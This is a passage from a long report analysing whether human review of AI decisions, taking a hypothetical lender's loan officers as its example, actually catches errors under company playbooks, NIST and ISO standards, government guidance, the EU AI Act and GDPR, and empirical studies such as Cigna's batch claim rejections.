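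The concern about reliance is mostly that people will rely on AI too little. Microsoft warns of low adoption, resistance and agents that nobody uses, and suggests judging a centre of excellence partly by how many people adopt what it produces. It also says employees should know when to apply their own judgement, which is a good goal, and Tavantzis and colleagues name over-reliance as a problem. The lender would still need a way to notice when an officer agrees with the AI too often.

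The playbooks do better on authority, at least for managers. Microsoft wants companies to settle who can approve changes or stop an agent, and it criticises AI councils that exist "on paper" but can't decide anything. The playbooks offer less to the person reviewing outputs. AWS's training covers subjects such as prompt engineering and adapting models. Neither AWS's levels nor Microsoft's governance and culture criteria limit how many outputs one person has to review, so a lender could reach the highest level of either while giving an officer four minutes per file.

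Both companies recommend a great deal of monitoring, including logs, alerts, dashboards and regular reviews, but nearly all of it is for tracking the AI, not for checking that human oversight catches errors. Although neither company suggests it, the lender could use the same logs to check its reviewers, by comparing what the AI recommended, what the officer decided and what a second officer concluded from the same file.

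### The defence that standards fill the gap

AWS and Microsoft could reply that nobody should use a playbook alone. Microsoft tells companies to start from established frameworks, such as its own responsible AI principles or the US AI Risk Management Framework, and adapt them. AWS tells them to comply with industry standards and regulations. On this view, a playbook helps a company introduce AI and a risk standard helps it avoid harm, so it is unfair to criticise either for leaving out what the other covers.

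This division of labour is reasonable, but it depends on how the company combines the two. Suppose the lender's directors reward managers for reaching level 400 and leave the risk standard to the compliance team. The managers then have a reason to raise adoption but no reason to find out whether officers catch mistakes. The directors could fix this by letting managers claim a higher level only after a test has shown how the officers and the AI perform, separately and together, on the lender's own applications.

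The defence also assumes that the standards ask for this evidence.

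## What do risk-management standards and government guidance ask of the overseer?

Risk-management standards go further on human oversight than company playbooks do. An organisation that follows them decides who oversees its AI, trains those people and keeps records of their work. But it can usually do this without learning how many of the AI's errors the overseers catch.

### NIST's four functions

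NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary framework for organisations of any size and sector. NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. NIST divides the management of AI risk into four functions:

- **Govern** sets the policies, roles and culture for the whole organisation.
- **Map** establishes what a particular system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
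- **Measure** tests the system and tracks its risks.
- **Manage** decides what to do about those risks, including whether to use the system at all.

The functions in NIST's framework contain 72 subcategories. Most describe a result the organisation should reach and leave the method open. NIST says the subcategories are not a checklist and that users may select from them. A lender can therefore truthfully claim to use the framework while skipping the parts about oversight.

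Three subcategories deal most directly with the overseer. Under Govern 3.2, the organisation has policies that define and distinguish people's roles in overseeing AI and in "human-AI configurations", NIST's term for ways of dividing work between people and AI. Under Map 3.4, it defines, assesses and documents how operators become proficient in judging the system's performance and trustworthiness, and under Map 3.5 it does the same for its human oversight processes.

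For Govern 3.2, the lender might write a policy under which the loan officer decides each case, a credit manager settles difficult ones and an analyst looks for drift. For Map 3.4, it could teach officers how accurate the AI is and where it is weak, then check that they have learned it. This is close to the training Lee and See favour in their account of trust. For Map 3.5, the lender would document the review procedure and assess it.

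The subcategory doesn't specify how NIST wants the oversight process to be "assessed". A compliance officer could read the procedure and confirm that it is complete, or the lender could give its officers 50 old applications that the AI got wrong and count how many they correct. Both are assessments, but only the second shows whether the process catches errors.

Some other subcategories would help the officer. Map 2.2 covers documenting the limits of the AI's knowledge and how people may use and oversee its output. Manage 2.4 covers giving people the responsibility and the means to switch off a system that isn't performing as intended. Manage 4.1 covers monitoring after deployment, including ways to appeal and override decisions. Appeals are especially useful to a lender because they are one of the few ways it can learn that it wrongly refused someone.

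### The open questions in NIST's appendix

NIST is candid about how much remains unknown. In an appendix on human-AI interaction, it lists four issues that need more thought and research:

1. Organisations need to define people's roles clearly, because an AI may decide by itself, pass a case to an expert or offer a second opinion. Some systems, such as models that improve video compression, may not need human oversight at all.
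2. People bring their own biases to building and using AI, and an opaque system can make those biases worse.
3. The results of human-AI interaction vary. In some conditions the AI amplifies human biases, so that the two together make more biased decisions than either would alone. In well-organised teams, the two can complement each other.
4. People interpret AI outputs and explanations in different ways.

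The third issue anticipates the main finding of Vaccaro's meta-analysis, which appeared more than a year later. Govern 3.2 addresses the first issue, and Govern 4.1, on encouraging critical thinking, partly addresses the second, but NIST's subcategories do little about the third. None calls for comparing how the person and the AI perform together with how each performs alone. NIST says in its introduction to the Measure function that measuring risk includes tracking metrics for human-AI configurations, yet none of the function's 22 subcategories mentions them.

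Two subcategories could lead an organisation to make part of the comparison, though it would have to make the connection itself. Measure 1.2 covers regularly assessing whether existing controls are effective. An officer who reviews the AI's recommendations is a control, so the lender could take this as a reason to test her. Manage 2.1 covers considering workable alternatives to AI, which could prompt the lender to measure how well its officers do without it.

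The appendix also says that researchers need to study how far people are "empowered and incentivized to challenge AI system output". It suggests that data on how often and why people overrule AI "may be useful to collect and analyze". The reasons would probably be more useful to the lender than the frequency. If an officer overrules a refusal because of an employer's letter that the AI never saw, the lender makes the loan and later learns whether the customer repays. After a few hundred such cases, it would know which of the officer's reasons to trust. It can't check her reasons for overruling approvals this way, because no loan is made.

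When NIST published version 1.0 of the framework, it had not shown that the framework works. It planned to evaluate its effectiveness later and encouraged users to do the same. The expected benefits it listed included better processes, clearer documentation, a stronger culture and more information sharing, but not fewer wrong decisions.

### Generative AI and the 2026 revision

NIST released a companion profile for generative AI in July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. One of the 12 risks the profile lists is "human-AI configuration", which includes relying on an AI too much, rejecting its output because it came from an algorithm, treating it as human and becoming emotionally attached to it.

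NIST recognises that a poor arrangement between a person and an AI can do harm even if the AI works as designed, and one of the actions it suggests is to track how such arrangements turn out. This is closer to a test of oversight than anything in the three subcategories on the overseer, but it is only a suggestion and applies only to generative AI. A lender whose AI produces only credit scores might never read the profile, although its officers could have the same problems with reliance.

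NIST is also revising the main framework, and its website still listed the new version as in progress in August 2026. NIST says the White House instructed it, in the AI Action Plan of July 2025, to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Govern 3.2, the framework's clearest statement about the overseer's role, is in a category about workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility. Deleting that whole category would remove the statement too, though NIST could easily move it elsewhere. NIST could also use the revision to turn the appendix's open questions into subcategories, since researchers know much more about them than they did in 2023.

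### What an ISO auditor can certify

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles, procedures and reviews an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard follows the same model as ISO's standards for quality and information security. An independent body can audit an organisation against the standard and issue a certificate, which the organisation can show its customers.

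To qualify, an organisation has to set objectives, assess risks, assess how its AI systems could affect people, make sure its staff are competent, keep records, audit itself and have management review the results. The standard also lists controls in an annex. The organisation explains in a "statement of applicability" which of these it uses and why it leaves out the rest. The guidance that accompanies the controls mentions human reviewers with the authority to override an AI's decisions.

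The table shows the main records the lender would need. NIST's framework is voluntary, so its column applies only if the lender chooses those subcategories.

| Subject | Under NIST's framework | Under ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | A policy that separates the officer's role from those of managers and analysts | The responsibilities and authority that management has assigned |
| Skill | How officers learn the AI's performance and limits, and how the lender assesses this | Evidence of competence, such as training records |
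| Review | The oversight procedure and an assessment of it | The procedure, if the lender uses it as a control, and records that staff followed it |
| Effects on applicants | The likelihood and size of each impact | An impact assessment of the AI system |
| Follow-up | Plans for monitoring, appeals and overrides | Results of monitoring, internal audits and management reviews |

The lender could fill in every row without ever comparing its officers' decisions with the right answers.

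ISO and IEC have also been developing separate guidance on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. It was still a draft in 2025, so organisations should check its status before relying on it. Because it offers guidance instead of requirements, auditors would not be able to certify organisations against it the way they can with ISO/IEC 42001.

### Evidence of a process and evidence of performance

An audit mostly produces process evidence, which shows that an organisation has set up a review and that its staff carry it out. Performance evidence shows what the review achieves, such as how many errors it catches and how many it introduces.

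Suppose an auditor draws 60 of the lender's files at random and finds an officer's name, the time of the decision and a reason in each. If officers had skipped the review on 5% of all files, she would have had less than a 5% chance of drawing 60 complete ones. She can therefore be fairly confident that officers nearly always follow the procedure.

If the AI is right 80% of the time, about 12 of its recommendations in those files were wrong. The auditor can't tell which ones, or whether the officers corrected any of them. An officer who studied a file for ten minutes may have left the same record as one who glanced at it. To find out, the auditor would need someone to work out the right decision on each file independently, which is slow and expensive.

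ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to evaluate whether their management system is effective, but lets them choose what to measure. If the lender's objective is for officers to review every recommendation, signatures are enough to show that it has met the objective. If its objective is for the officers and the AI together to make fewer mistakes than the AI alone, the auditor would have to ask for the results of that comparison. A lender can therefore build a proper test of its oversight into a certified system, but it can also be certified without one.

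Standards bodies have good reasons to concentrate on process. The same standard has to work for a hospital, a bank and a maker of video software, so it can't set one rate at which reviewers must catch errors. Process evidence also costs less to collect, and it can expose serious faults, such as officers who can't access the documents they are supposed to check. Performance results go out of date when the supplier changes the model.

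These are good arguments against a universal pass mark, but they don't count against a duty to test. ISO could require every organisation that relies on human review to set its own target for that review and report the result. An auditor could check that as easily as training records.

### Guidance for governments and businesses

Governments have also written guidance for organisations that adopt AI. The UK, Australian and US documents below differ in audience and firmness.

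The UK government published its AI Playbook for public bodies in February 2025. One of its ten principles is that public bodies should have meaningful human control at the right stages. People should validate high-risk decisions that AI has influenced. If an AI system, such as a chatbot, responds too quickly for anyone to review each response, the public body should test it fully before launch and check it regularly afterwards. This distinction is sensible because people can't review every chatbot message. It also shows that testing can replace some human review, though organisations that review decisions by hand have just as much reason to test their reviewers.

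Australia's National AI Centre published its Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025. The guidance is voluntary, and it is the only one of the three documents written for private firms such as the lender. Its fifth practice is to test and monitor AI, and its sixth is to maintain human control. A firm that treated these as separate tasks could test its AI thoroughly without ever testing the people who control it.

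The US memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's budget office issued in April 2025, is binding, but only on federal agencies. For high-impact uses of AI, an agency must test the system before deployment, train and assess its operators, and provide suitable human oversight, intervention and accountability. An agency that can't meet these minimum practices must stop using the system unless it obtains a waiver, which makes the memorandum the strictest of the three. Assessing operators could also produce evidence of their performance, if the agency tests whether they notice errors and not just whether they finished a course.

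None of the three sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Governments can replace any of them without passing a law, so an organisation should check that it has the current version.

### A bank regulator's view of the reviewer

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, has published more specific guidance. OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), a bulletin of 4 November, announced a framework to help its examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, which the US government now calls "super intelligence". The framework covers credit decisions, among other uses. It applies mainly to AI agents and generative AI, while older principles on managing models apply to simpler systems. If the lender were a national bank, which guidance applied would depend on whether its AI wrote a credit assessment or only calculated a score.

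The OCC distinguishes between a human in the loop and a human on the loop much as the European guidelines do. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*, the OCC adds that a reviewer must have the expertise, information, authority and capacity to evaluate the system's actions and to reject, change or halt them. Clicking a button to approve those actions isn't necessarily meaningful oversight. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) likewise says the OCC focuses on whether staff have a "practical ability to intervene".

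Capacity is the most valuable item on that list because NIST's three subcategories on the overseer don't mention it. An examiner could ask how many files each officer reviews in a day. If an officer reviewed 120 in an eight-hour shift, each file would get at most four minutes, and the examiner could reasonably doubt the review however well trained the officer was.

The OCC also groups its concerns into six "pillars", one of which is assurance, meaning evidence that the bank's controls continue to work. Because the OCC classes human review as a control, an examiner could ask a bank for proof that its reviewers catch errors. But examiners don't have to ask, and the framework creates no new requirements. Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that the OCC doesn't expect banks to use the framework to assess themselves.

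The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI and states in a footnote that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. The footnote is evidence that a review took place, but readers don't learn what mistakes the reviewer found.

### Does more human involvement lower the risk?

Many of these documents tell organisations to match the amount of human oversight to the level of risk. Kandikatla and Radeljić turn this idea into a procedure based partly on ISO's general standard for risk management.

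The organisation first rates the AI's influence on a decision, compared with other evidence, as low, medium or high. It then rates the consequences of a wrong decision on the same scale, based on how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and whether anyone could detect the error in time. A matrix combines the two ratings, much as if low counted for 0 points, medium for 1 and high for 2. A total of 0 means a low risk, 1 low-medium, 2 medium, 3 medium-high and 4 high. For example, an AI with a high influence on a decision with medium consequences scores 3, so the risk is medium-high.

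The highest risks call for a human in command, medium and medium-high risks for a human in the loop, and lower risks for a human on the loop. For example, scheduling patients' appointments needs only a human on the loop, while predicting which students will struggle needs a teacher or counsellor in the loop.

Bank loans score high on both counts, so Kandikatla and Radeljić assign them a human in command. In their example, a loan officer reviews the AI's recommendations, considers circumstances such as a recent change of job, and approves or overrules them. Elsewhere, though, they say credit approval typically requires a human in the loop. The officer's work would be much the same under either label, but "in command" adds the power to pause the AI if it proves biased. That power could prevent more harm than reviewing files one by one, provided somebody looks at enough cases together to notice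 the bias.

Neither the matrix nor the rule of sorting decisions by their stakes can show that adding a person makes a mistake less likely. Kandikatla and Radeljić illustrate their procedure with three scenarios from published work, but do not test whether the recommended oversight reduces harm in any of them.

In the earlier example, the officer's review lowered the share of correct decisions from the AI's 80% to 77%, which raised the number of wrong decisions per 1,000 applications from 200 to 230. If all mistakes are equally harmful, that is a 15% increase in expected harm. By following the matrix, the lender would have made its lending riskier while recording in its risk register that it had dealt with a high risk by adding the strongest form of oversight.

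An error that is hard to notice raises the risk rating and so brings in more human review, but the reviewer may struggle to notice it too. If the AI undervalues a certain kind of self-employment, and the loan officer learned the trade from the same past decisions that trained the AI, she may well agree with it. For such errors, the lender would do better to test the AI on loans with known outcomes, or to approve a few applicants it would normally refuse and see whether they repay.

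The rating for influence can also mislead. A lender might rate its AI's influence as medium because it describes the AI as one factor among many, even though officers follow its recommendation on 98 files out of 100. The officers may have independently reached the same decisions. To find out, the lender could have officers record their own decision on a sample of files before seeing the recommendation, then count how often they change it.

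The OCC has a similar problem, because it lets examiners consider the degree of human oversight when they classify risk. Greenberg Traurig describes four illustrative tiers, from tools under full human control to critical uses with some or full autonomy. A bank whose reviewers approve everything unread would seem to belong in a lower tier than it does, since its AI is effectively autonomous. The OCC's conditions for a meaningful reviewer offer some protection, as long as examiners check that the bank meets them before accepting its rating.

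### Answers to the four questions

None of these documents clearly requires an organisation to measure the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. NIST comes closest, because it acknowledges in its appendix that the combination can perform worse than either alone. The lender could make the comparison under Measure 1.2 and Manage 2.1 and present it as part of following the framework.

NIST's generative AI profile covers reliance better than most frameworks because it lists both automation bias and algorithm aversion as risks. NIST's main AI risk-management framework doesn't tell organisations to check their own reviewers for either.

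The standards are strongest on the overseer's skill and authority. Map 3.4 covers proficiency, ISO requires competent staff, and M-25-21 requires agencies to train and assess operators. They cover the overseer's time less fully. The OCC covers it best, by referring to capacity, but an examiner would still have to decide how many files are too many.

All of these frameworks allow a lender to test whether its oversight catches errors, and a conscientious lender could cite any of them to justify the cost. But a lender that did not want to find out could comply by assessing only its written procedures. NIST could narrow this gap in its revision by adding a few words to Map 3.5 so that organisations assess their oversight on cases where they already know the right answer.

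## What does the law require, and does required human review work?

Unlike voluntary standards, laws are binding on lenders. Many laws and official policies let organisations use AI for important decisions only if a person takes part. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on the human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance and manuals for particular systems. Green also concluded that people cannot reliably check algorithms.

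### Three ways to require a person

Green sorted the documents by the main principle behind each one.

| Approach | Documents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | Canada's rule that a person makes the final decision when a federal decision has a high impact |
| Require "meaningful" human input | 7 | Washington State's rule on government use of facial recognition |

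Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest to get around. In courts and child-welfare offices, a person usually makes the final decision already, so the restriction changes nothing. Elsewhere, an organisation can comply on paper by adding someone who approves whatever the algorithm recommends.

Ten of the 14 documents that stress discretion concern risk scores in American criminal courts and child protection. One is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences.

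None of the seven documents that ask for "meaningful" input defines it precisely. Together they suggest that the reviewer should have the competence and authority to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information instead of depending on its advice. Green replies that many officials already have that authority and often use it badly. Explanations can make people trust wrong answers, as they did in Bansal's experiments, and people still rely too much on automated advice after training.

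Green therefore concludes that people can't do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies make faulty systems look acceptable. He argues that officials should improve an algorithm or stop using it if they would trust it only when someone frequently overrules it.

Green found the documents in his survey by searching recent legislation, news and academic work, so his totals don't show how common each approach is worldwide. The EU's AI Act was still a proposal when he wrote. The second flaw he identifies depends largely on the first, because a safeguard that reassures people is much less of a problem if it works.

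### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR already applies to lenders in the EU. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

The lender may still automate the decision if this is necessary for a contract with the applicant, if a law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. When it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the applicant give her point of view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene.

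The decision isn't solely automated if the loan officer reads each file and decides for herself, but it probably is if she approves everything the AI recommends without looking. Green quotes guidance from European data protection authorities that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture". The EDPS also examines common assumptions about oversight, including the belief that a decision stops being automated once a human supervises the system.

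In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA calculated a score for her. The court held that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. A lender that buys scores therefore can't assume that a loan officer's final approval takes the process outside the rules on automated decisions. *Better Together*, an article on oversight and fairness, cites this ruling as one of two in which the court linked human intervention to fairness.

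Regulators still need a way to recognise when human review is only a token gesture. Under some of the guidance in Green's survey, a decision should count as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often. That could backfire by encouraging reviewers to overrule correct decisions. Suppose the lender's AI gets 99 of 100 applications right, and its officer overrules five to show that she is independent. Even if one of the five is the AI's only mistake, she has turned four correct decisions into wrong ones, and the lender's accuracy falls from 99% to 96%.

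The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 changed the UK's version of Article 22. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", a test that was previously in guidance. The Act also relaxes the restriction, so companies may generally automate significant decisions if they inform the people affected, let them respond to and contest the decision, and provide human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records.

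A British lender thus has less reason to employ a nominal reviewer just to avoid the restriction, and more reason to run a good appeals process. But the Act doesn't specify how long a reviewer must spend on a file, or how many mistakes she must catch, for her involvement to count as meaningful.

### What the AI Act asks of the builder and the lender

The AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. It divides oversight duties between the provider, which builds the system, and the deployer, which uses it. A lender that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

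Article 14 applies mainly to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The commentary *EU AI Act Human Oversight* points out that a written procedure for checking the output is not enough if the system makes checking impossible. The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer to carry out.

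The European Union's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* (2024) requires the lender, as deployer, to use the system as its instructions direct and to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

| Task | The provider | The lender |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Explains how accurate the system is and where it is weak | Chooses and trains officers who can use this information |
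| Automation bias | Supplies the system in a way that lets officers stay aware of the tendency | Trains officers and organises their work |
| Overruling | Makes it possible to disregard, reverse or stop the system | Gives officers the authority to do so |
| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on how the system performs in use | Monitors the system, keeps its logs and reports serious problems |

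Before first using the system, the lender also has to assess its likely impact on people's fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. It doesn't have to show that this oversight has caught any errors.

Nobody is clearly responsible for checking whether the provider's assumptions about human review match the deployer's practice. For example, the provider may assume that a loan officer will compare each recommendation with the applicant's bank statements, while the lender gives her four minutes per file. Article 26 leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources, so the provider can't insist on ten minutes. The "necessary support" in the article could reasonably include enough time, but the article doesn't mention time.

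Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on AI, but awareness has not prevented it in experiments. A regulator would also struggle to prove that an officer had deferred too much. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that proof requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, which people can disagree about. For example, if a provider and a lender define fairness differently, the officer may not know which definition to apply. The paper concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only workable way to prove automation bias.

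### New dates and unfinished standards

A lender doesn't yet have to meet these duties. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, which include those used for credit assessment, as the National Law Review reports. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

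Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Articles 14 and 26. The GDPR is a separate law, so the delay doesn't exempt the lender from human review under its Article 22.

The amendment also softened organisations' more general duty to ensure that their staff know enough about AI. They now have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge. Article 26 separately requires training for people who oversee high-risk systems, so a lender will still have to train its loan officers by December 2027.

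The delay was partly because technical standards were late. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting them, and one draft covers logging, transparency and human oversight. Once the EU publishes the reference to such a standard, a provider who follows it is presumed to meet the parts of the Act it covers. Companies will therefore probably treat the standard's wording as the practical meaning of Article 14.

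The standards are written for providers, so they will cover the design of the lender's software more than the workload of the lender's officers. The most valuable requirement they could add is a trial in which typical users try to catch the system's known errors. A standard that required only a stop button, an override function and a warning about automation bias would give providers more detail to follow but would not produce evidence that oversight works.

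### Judges and child-welfare staff

American courts have used risk scores for years, and judges are free to overrule them. Green reports that in several places judges often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than towards white defendants with the same score.

Kentucky required judges to consult a risk tool when deciding on bail. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Megan Stevenson, which found that the judges adjusted to the tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old habits. A lender that measured its officers only in the first month after introducing an AI could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

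It is hard to tell whether someone was wrong to overrule an algorithm. A judge who detains a defendant, for example, never learns whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a method to deal with this problem and applied it to bail decisions. They estimated that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events.

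This supports Green's view of the average reviewer, but also shows that some people can review well. A court or lender that measured its reviewers individually could learn from the best ones, or give them the hardest cases.

Evidence from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is more encouraging. Its child-welfare hotline uses a tool that predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display wrong scores for some children. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the correct ones and found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to overrule it. Green acknowledges that staff overrode many of the tool's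 errors.

Nobody had told the staff which scores were wrong, but they had heard the caller's account and could look up the family's records, so they had a basis for doubting a score that didn't fit. The errors also came from a malfunction, whereas a tool that works as designed but has learned an old prejudice may give scores that look plausible to staff who share it. The study is good evidence that people can catch some errors in real work, but weaker evidence that they can catch discrimination.

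### 1.2 seconds a claim

The Allegheny staff had time to think about each case, but in March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were signing off rejections in batches. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's software picked out the claims for rejection when the treatment didn't match the company's list of approved diagnoses.

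Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to ProPublica. That is about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said he could submit 50 rejections in ten seconds.

Cigna disputed the report. It said the software sorted routine claims by simple matching, did not use AI, and ran only after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care. Nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors' signatures added almost nothing to the software's accuracy, though simple matching may well have produced the right answer for most of these claims.

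The case provides little evidence of how well doctors can review claims, because they hardly had a chance to try. A court or regulator assessing whether human review is a mere formality should therefore consider how long reviewers spend on each case before how often they disagree. Time spent can only rule out a real review, because an officer may keep a file open while doing something else.

### A biased AI in hiring and lending

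The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would prevent discrimination by an AI. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany.

The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public to act as applicants. In the lending version, applicants received money that grew in an investment, then decided how much to pay back. In the hiring version, they did as many sums as they could in five minutes. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each. They earned more if the applicant they chose repaid more or solved more sums.

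About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that took both into account, favouring men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite the warning, participants followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one, though they didn't follow either very closely. Even when an AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either AI.

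The recommendations still changed who got chosen. Participants without an AI tended to favour women. Those with the fair AI showed no gender bias, while those with the generic AI were biased against women. The fair AI did not remove the bias over nationality. Participants' own preferences also influenced their choices, with or without an AI.

So the professionals lost money because they rejected too much good advice, and they still followed enough biased advice to discriminate. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. If a lender responded by telling officers to overrule the AI more often, the officers' own preferences would have more influence on lending decisions. EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in the Commission's summary of the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it. The Commission had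 proposed human oversight as a safeguard in the AI Act about two years before the research took place.

The experiment greatly simplified a loan officer's work. Participants saw six facts about each applicant and could not ask for documents or make phone calls. Their pay depended on the applicant's performance, not on fairness, though the same may well be true of real loan officers. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants saw their role as representing their employer and weren't willing to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule an AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

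Recruiters at Jobindex, a Danish job site, seem to have done better. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters and the AI together produced more gender-balanced lists of candidates than either did alone. The recruiters take part in the whole process, analysing the job advertisement, assessing the AI's recommendations and adding candidates from their own searches. This gives them more ways to correct a skewed list than just accepting or rejecting names one at a time would. But the study covers only one company, and a balanced list doesn't show whether the candidates were suitable.

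### What the reviewer stands to lose

Cigna's doctors lacked time, and some of the advisers in Poland's employment offices lacked real authority to overrule the algorithm. The American judges usually had that authority, but most of those in the bail study made poor decisions when they overruled the algorithm. Authority lets a reviewer correct mistakes but doesn't help her find them.

Incentives may explain part of the difference. If a judge releases a defendant who then commits a serious crime, the newspapers may report it, but if she detains someone who would have done nothing wrong, nobody will know. Detaining is therefore the safest choice for the judge, whatever the score recommends.

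The lender's officer faces a similar choice. Suppose the AI recommends refusing an applicant who she thinks would repay. If she approves the loan and it goes bad, her name is on the override, but if she turns away a good customer, the mistake stays hidden. She can protect herself by following the AI's refusals, even if she believes many of them are wrong. A daily target for completed files adds to the pressure, since disagreeing usually takes longer than agreeing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* therefore says that overruling the system should not harm the careers of people whose employer measures how much work they get through.

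Article 26 gives the officer authority but doesn't regulate her bonus. The lender could help by judging a year of her overrides together, instead of investigating each loan that goes bad. If 80 of 100 applicants she approved against the AI's advice repaid, her overrides might have been worthwhile overall, depending on how much the lender earns from a repaid loan and loses on a bad one.

### Who takes the blame

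An officer can also be blamed for following the AI. In a 2019 paper about accidents with automated systems, M. C. Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where the person nearest to the accident takes the blame, often after having little control over what happened. This protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot handed control to the pilots. Many accounts blamed the pilots, with less attention to how automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand.

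Green describes a similar case in Detroit. The police arrested an innocent Black man because a facial recognition system had matched him to a suspect. The three companies that produced the system blamed its users. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

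Blaming the detective was partly fair, because he should have investigated further. But others had decided to buy an unreliable system and give it to detectives. If a lender's AI recommended the wrong decision 96% of the time, it would make more sense to ask why the lender had bought it than why a loan officer missed one of its errors.

Human review can also help an organisation defend itself before anything goes wrong. Austria's public employment service praised the objectivity and precision of an algorithm that helped sort job seekers, but when critics objected, it said the algorithm gave only a "second opinion" that staff would review. A lender could likewise advertise faster and more accurate decisions while telling a refused applicant that an officer had made the choice.

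The AI Act offers the officer some protection, because Article 26 places its duties on the deploying organisation. If the lender gave her no training and four minutes per file, her mistake might be evidence that the lender had broken the law. This would help her only if a regulator looked into her working conditions as well as her decision, and the lender could still discipline her.

### Review as a right to be heard

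Defenders of human review can accept most of this evidence and reply that review also exists to protect applicants' rights and dignity. Green himself thinks that individual justice requires human judgement when a decision involves ethics or context.

This is a good argument for review on request, which differs from checking every file. An applicant who appeals can bring a letter about her new job or point out that the AI has confused her with someone else. The officer then has information the AI lacked, which is when people are most likely to improve on its decision. An appeal can therefore both respect the applicant and lead to a better decision.

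However, appeals help only people who make them. Green notes that many people don't know they can ask for a review or can't manage the effort, and that a review may come after the harm has happened. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal rejections from its process.

Suppose the lender's AI refuses 1,000 applicants by itself and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If 5% of the applicants appeal, and those wrongly refused are as likely to appeal as the rest, an officer will see about 10 of the 200 mistakes. Even if she corrects all 10, 190 remain. The lender could catch more mistakes by putting a review button in the refusal message and telling applicants which facts counted against them. It would still need another way to find mistakes that nobody reports.

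The argument from dignity also doesn't justify a review too hurried to catch errors, because a doctor who rejects a claim in 1.2 seconds hasn't listened to the patient.

### The four questions

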